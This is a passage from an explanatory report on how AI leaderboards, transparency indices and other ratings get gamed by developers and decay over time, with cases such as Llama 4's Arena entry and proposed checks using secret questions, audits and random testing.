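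Testing variants is useful if the developer releases the one that users like best. But Llama 4's published score, though accurate, was for a version that customers couldn't get. TechCrunch reported that this version had ranked second, while the one that people could download came 32nd. Willison (2025) quotes a statement in which Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was customised for human preference.

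The study also tested whether developers could train for the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model with different shares of Arena data and compared them on two tests:

| Arena data in the training mix | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-style questions | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

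The win rate more than doubled, but general knowledge did not improve. Arena replied, fairly, that the win-rate test uses 500 fixed questions and a language model as judge, so it doesn't show what human voters would have preferred. Singh and colleagues chose the test because its rankings had correlated 98.6% with Arena's, but that correlation was measured on models that nobody had trained for the test and may not hold after such training.

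One part of the dispute, over the share of open models, was mostly about definitions. Arena put the share at 40.9% and said the study had put it at 8.8%. The 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Adding the models whose weights anyone can download brings the study's own total to almost 39%.

Arena has since tightened its rules. To get a score at launch for a model available early on the site, a developer must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical (Arena, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, 2026). If it isn't, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. But developers may still test several private variants and withdraw any of them, so the main incentive to try many versions remains.

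### Three editions of a transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gives companies one point for each of 100 facts they disclose about their models, such as the computing power used in training. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, report that the average rose from 37 to 58 and then fell to about 41. Between editions the index changed its indicators, its companies or its way of collecting evidence, so the averages alone don't show whether companies became more open. The last column follows only companies that appear in both the current and the previous edition:

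| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Average score | Change for the same companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | Original 100 | 37 | – |
| 2024 | 14 | Original 100 | 58 | +19 |
| 2025 | 13 | Revised 100 | 41 | −6 |

The rise in scores in 2024 came mostly from genuine disclosure. The eight developers rated in both years gained almost as much as the overall average did, and the indicators stayed the same, though the method changed. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information, while in 2024, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), 14 of the 19 developers they contacted sent in reports. Companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators. A company could earn some of these points easily, for example by stating that it used no human labour to create its training data. But since the index measures disclosure, publishing a fact to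 win a point counts as improvement rather than gaming.

The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. About two-thirds of it comes from changes in which companies were rated. Newcomers such as xAI and Midjourney, which scored 14 points each, replaced developers that had scored well. Among the nine companies that stayed, IBM gained 31 points and the writing-software company Writer gained 16, while the other seven lost about 15 on average.

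That loss reflects both less disclosure and harder questions. Only one of the seven indicators on how people use the models came from the earlier editions, and the seven on monitoring after release form a new group. Mistral, which lost 37 points, sent a report in 2024 but not in 2025, so the researchers had to gather the evidence themselves. Some companies clearly stopped disclosing some information. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024, but not for its 2025 model. Comparing scores on the unchanged indicators would show how common this was.

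The original *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) included a plan to adjust its indicators as the field changed. These adjustments keep the index relevant, but they also prevent anyone from measuring exactly how much disclosure fell.

Weak incentives are a likely reason the gains of 2024 did not last. The 2025 edition scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and all five placed in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) interviewed developers for *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* and found that developers give such disclosures low priority unless they help to sell the product or satisfy a law.

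### Private test questions in a simulated market

No experiment in a real market has yet shown how the whole market responds when raters stop publishing their test questions. Dave and colleagues tested this in their simulated market. Over 40 monthly rounds, 13 benchmarks score the developers, and customers' satisfaction depends on how far a model has the abilities they need. The study mainly measures the gap between a benchmark's score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs it matches best.

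When all 13 benchmarks went from public to private, the gap narrowed on 10 and widened on three: instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. In these runs, language models made the developers' decisions. When simple rules made the decisions instead, the gap narrowed on nine.

This happens because the simulated private questions draw on a slightly different mix of abilities from the public ones. Suppose a medical benchmark is 65% knowledge and 35% reasoning, and a model scores 50 on knowledge and 70 on reasoning. Its public score is 57. If the private questions are half knowledge and half reasoning, the score rises to 60, but the model is no more useful to a doctor. When the shift gives more weight to a weaker ability, the score falls and the gap usually narrows.

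The result supports private tests much less than "10 out of 13" suggests. In the rule-based runs, at least 93% of the change came from rescoring the same abilities with different weights, and almost none from developers behaving differently. When private questions had exactly the same mix as public ones, the consistent pattern disappeared. Dave and colleagues say the simulation does not predict any real market. Its practical lesson is that a rater should check whether its private questions test the same abilities as its public ones.

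### Checks that rated parties can't prepare for

Unannounced checks work only if their timing is hard to guess. US nursing-home inspections are officially unannounced, but they come about once a year. Geng, Stevenson and Grabowski (2019) used payroll records to show that homes put more staff on duty around an inspection and fewer afterwards. Checks at random intervals would give homes less chance to prepare.

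A rater of AI agents could open ordinary customer accounts and send test requests at random times. This would test the product that customers get, and it would have caught the difference between the two versions of Llama 4. But each check is small. If a rater finds 2 failures in 200 requests, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 3.6%, so the rater needs many checks before it can rank firms. The firm must also consent in advance to some requests, such as a false claim for a refund, though it doesn't have to agree to the date.

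The evidence for withholding test items is better, at least as a safeguard against selective reporting. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured how much the reported score is inflated when a developer tries several setups on a test and reports the best result. The score was too high by 1.5 percentage points with 3 setups and by 4.0 points with 50. When the final score came from separate questions, the error never exceeded 0.4 points.

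The questions may not stay secret for long, because if a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer receives every question the rater sends. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the requests they received from Arena in December 2024 reappeared word for word in January, so even questions from the public repeat often enough to be worth collecting. A rater therefore has to replace its questions regularly or run the model where the developer can't see the questions.

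Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in the test. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of relying on evaluators that hide some or all of their methods. A reasonable compromise is to publish each set of questions once it is no longer in use.

### Auditing reports and rewarding disclosure

The nursing-home ratings are the strongest case for outside audits, because hospital bills showed that the homes had left out two-fifths of serious falls. The staffing measure improved when the government replaced the homes' own figures with payroll records. In July 2018, Kaiser Health News reported that almost 1,400 homes had their staffing ratings cut because they had too few registered nurses on duty or had not supplied the payroll data. A refund agent could similarly be checked against bank records and customer complaints, which the firm can't easily edit.

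AI developers' own test reports often omit the basic settings an auditor needs to repeat the test. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel and colleagues compared cases where a developer and an outsider had reported the same kind of result. Outsiders gave these settings in 16.6% of cases, and developers gave them in none.

Audits are expensive, and how many a rater needs depends on the penalties. In the earlier example of an incident that only the firm knows about, suppose that reporting it costs the firm 2 and that being caught hiding it costs 4. Auditors must then find half of all hidden incidents to make hiding them unprofitable. If an audit uncovers 80% of the incidents a firm has hidden, the rater needs to audit 63% of firms each year. Two changes would reduce that number:

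| Cost of reporting | Cost if caught hiding | Share of firms to audit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 63% |
| 1 | 4 | 31% |
| 2 | 20 | 13% |

Lighter penalties for prompt disclosure thus halve the number of audits. Heavier penalties for concealment reduce it further, but they also punish firms that honestly overlooked an incident and may encourage firms to keep poor logs.

None of the cases above tested lighter penalties, so the support for them comes mainly from such reasoning. Lighter penalties encourage reporting, but they also weaken the incentive to prevent incidents. They can also distort the rating. If a promptly reported incident counts as half an incident, the published rate will be too low for the most open firms. An insurer can avoid this by counting every incident in full when it estimates the rate, then giving a separate discount for prompt reports.

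Governments could go further and keep the reporter's name secret. Trout and colleagues recommend a voluntary, anonymised database for AI incidents, modelled on NASA's system for aviation. The database would help engineers learn from failures, but a rater couldn't use it to compare firms.

### Changing the indicators or the grades

Changing indicators makes it harder to train for a particular test and lets a rater drop measures that firms have learned to inflate. In 2015, the US government raised its standards for nursing homes' self-reported quality measures, and the share of homes with four or five stars on those measures fell from close to 80% to about half. The measures distinguished between homes again, but a home that lost a star had not necessarily got worse, and the homes still supplied the data.

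A rater can keep results comparable by scoring every party on both the old and the new indicators in the year of the change. The transparency index could have done this for its nine returning companies. This takes extra work, and the old indicators are of little use for the comparison if firms know those indicators are about to be dropped. A rater could also keep most of its indicators fixed and replace a few each year, but this gives firms more time to learn the fixed ones.

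Coarser grades address a different weakness, that small differences in score often mean nothing. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) tested 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 of them, the difference was too small to show that the higher-scoring model was better, even before allowing for private testing. One of the three remaining leads would also become inconclusive if the developer had privately tested as few as three variants. Giving such models the same grade would remove the reward for gaining a point or two by luck.

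Grades, like pass marks, encourage gaming just below each boundary, as happened with New York's restaurant scores. Publishing the score with its margin of error instead avoids this, though many buyers will probably still look only at the rank.

Another approach, from Yang and Chen, is to calculate how many hidden variants there could be before luck might explain each lead. That number depends on how similar the variants are, because near-identical models offer little to choose from. In their examples, 27 related variants give as much room for luck as 5 to 19 unrelated ones. Outsiders can't measure the similarity of models they have never seen, so requiring developers to disclose every variant and its score would be simpler and more informative.

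### Raters who lose money when they are wrong

An insurer that underestimates a firm's risk pays more claims, so it has a reason to check whether a good score is deserved. The agencies that rated mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis were in the opposite position. Issuers paid them, they gave top grades to securities that later collapsed, and investors bore most of the losses. Yet the insurer AIG also lost heavily on such securities, so having money at stake didn't guarantee good judgement.

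The same doubt applies to AI. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at the Lloyd's insurance market thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Most of the risk from agents also falls under ordinary policies that don't mention AI or charge for it. An insurer has little reason to rate an agent carefully until it prices that risk separately.

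Using insurers as raters has other drawbacks. Insurers care about the losses they have to pay, so harm above the policy limit, or harm to people who can't sue, may not affect their ratings. They may also keep their claims data private, since it gives them an advantage over competitors. And an insurer that is unsure about a firm can refuse to cover it, which protects the insurer but gives the public no information about the firm.

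### How to test whether a rating has decayed

A rater can plan for decay before it publishes anything:

1. Produce the ratings privately for a period, and record how well they predict later incidents.
2. Publish them, and measure predictive validity again with the same definition of an incident.
3. Measure the same change for similar parties that don't have a public rating.
4. Keep some indicators secret, and compare their trend with that of the published ones.
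5. Track the people whom rated parties stop serving.

Comparing steps 1 and 2 directly takes a lot of data. Suppose the area under the curve falls from 0.75 to 0.65 after publication, and one agent in ten has an incident. For an 80% chance of detecting that fall, the rater needs about 1,400 agents in each period, including 140 with incidents. An insurer with many policies might manage this, but nobody could do it for nine AI developers.

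Step 3 matters because validity can also fall for reasons unrelated to gaming, such as a new generation of models. The restaurant study shows how much can depend on this step, since Los Angeles looked like a success until researchers found the same change in neighbouring counties.

Luck will make the highest scores fall on a second test even without gaming. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that this happens with a fixed set of models tested once on questions they have never seen, because sorting by score favours models that were lucky. The rater should therefore calculate the expected fall. If agents average 80%, the top agent scores 95%, and the credibility weight is 0.6, the top agent's expected score on new questions is 80 + 0.6 × 15, or 89%. Only a score clearly below 89% would suggest a problem.

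For small groups, step 4 is the most practical. In this invented example, a rater tests one agent on two sets of questions of the same kind and difficulty:

| | Before publication | One year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published questions | 80% | 92% | +12 points |
| Secret questions | 79% | 83% | +4 points |

About a third of the improvement carried over to questions the developer had not seen. With 1,000 questions in each set, the 8-point difference between the gains on seen and unseen questions has a margin of error of about 5 points, so it is probably not due to luck. With 200 questions in each set, the margin would be about 10 points, and the rater couldn't rule out luck.

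The secret indicators must measure the same thing as the published ones. Singh and colleagues' experiment does not meet this requirement, because scores on a test of general knowledge might stay flat even if a model had become better at conversation. The rater should also keep the secret indicators out of the rating permanently, since developers will start working on them as soon as they count toward it.

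Step 5 covers harm that the other steps can miss, such as harm to heart patients who did not get surgery. For refund agents, the rater could follow a random sample of all customers who ask for a refund, including those the agent turns away, and record how many receive what they are owed.

The incentive to game a rating grows with its use, so a rater should repeat these checks whenever the stakes rise, for example when a regulator adopts the rating or an insurer starts using it to set premiums.
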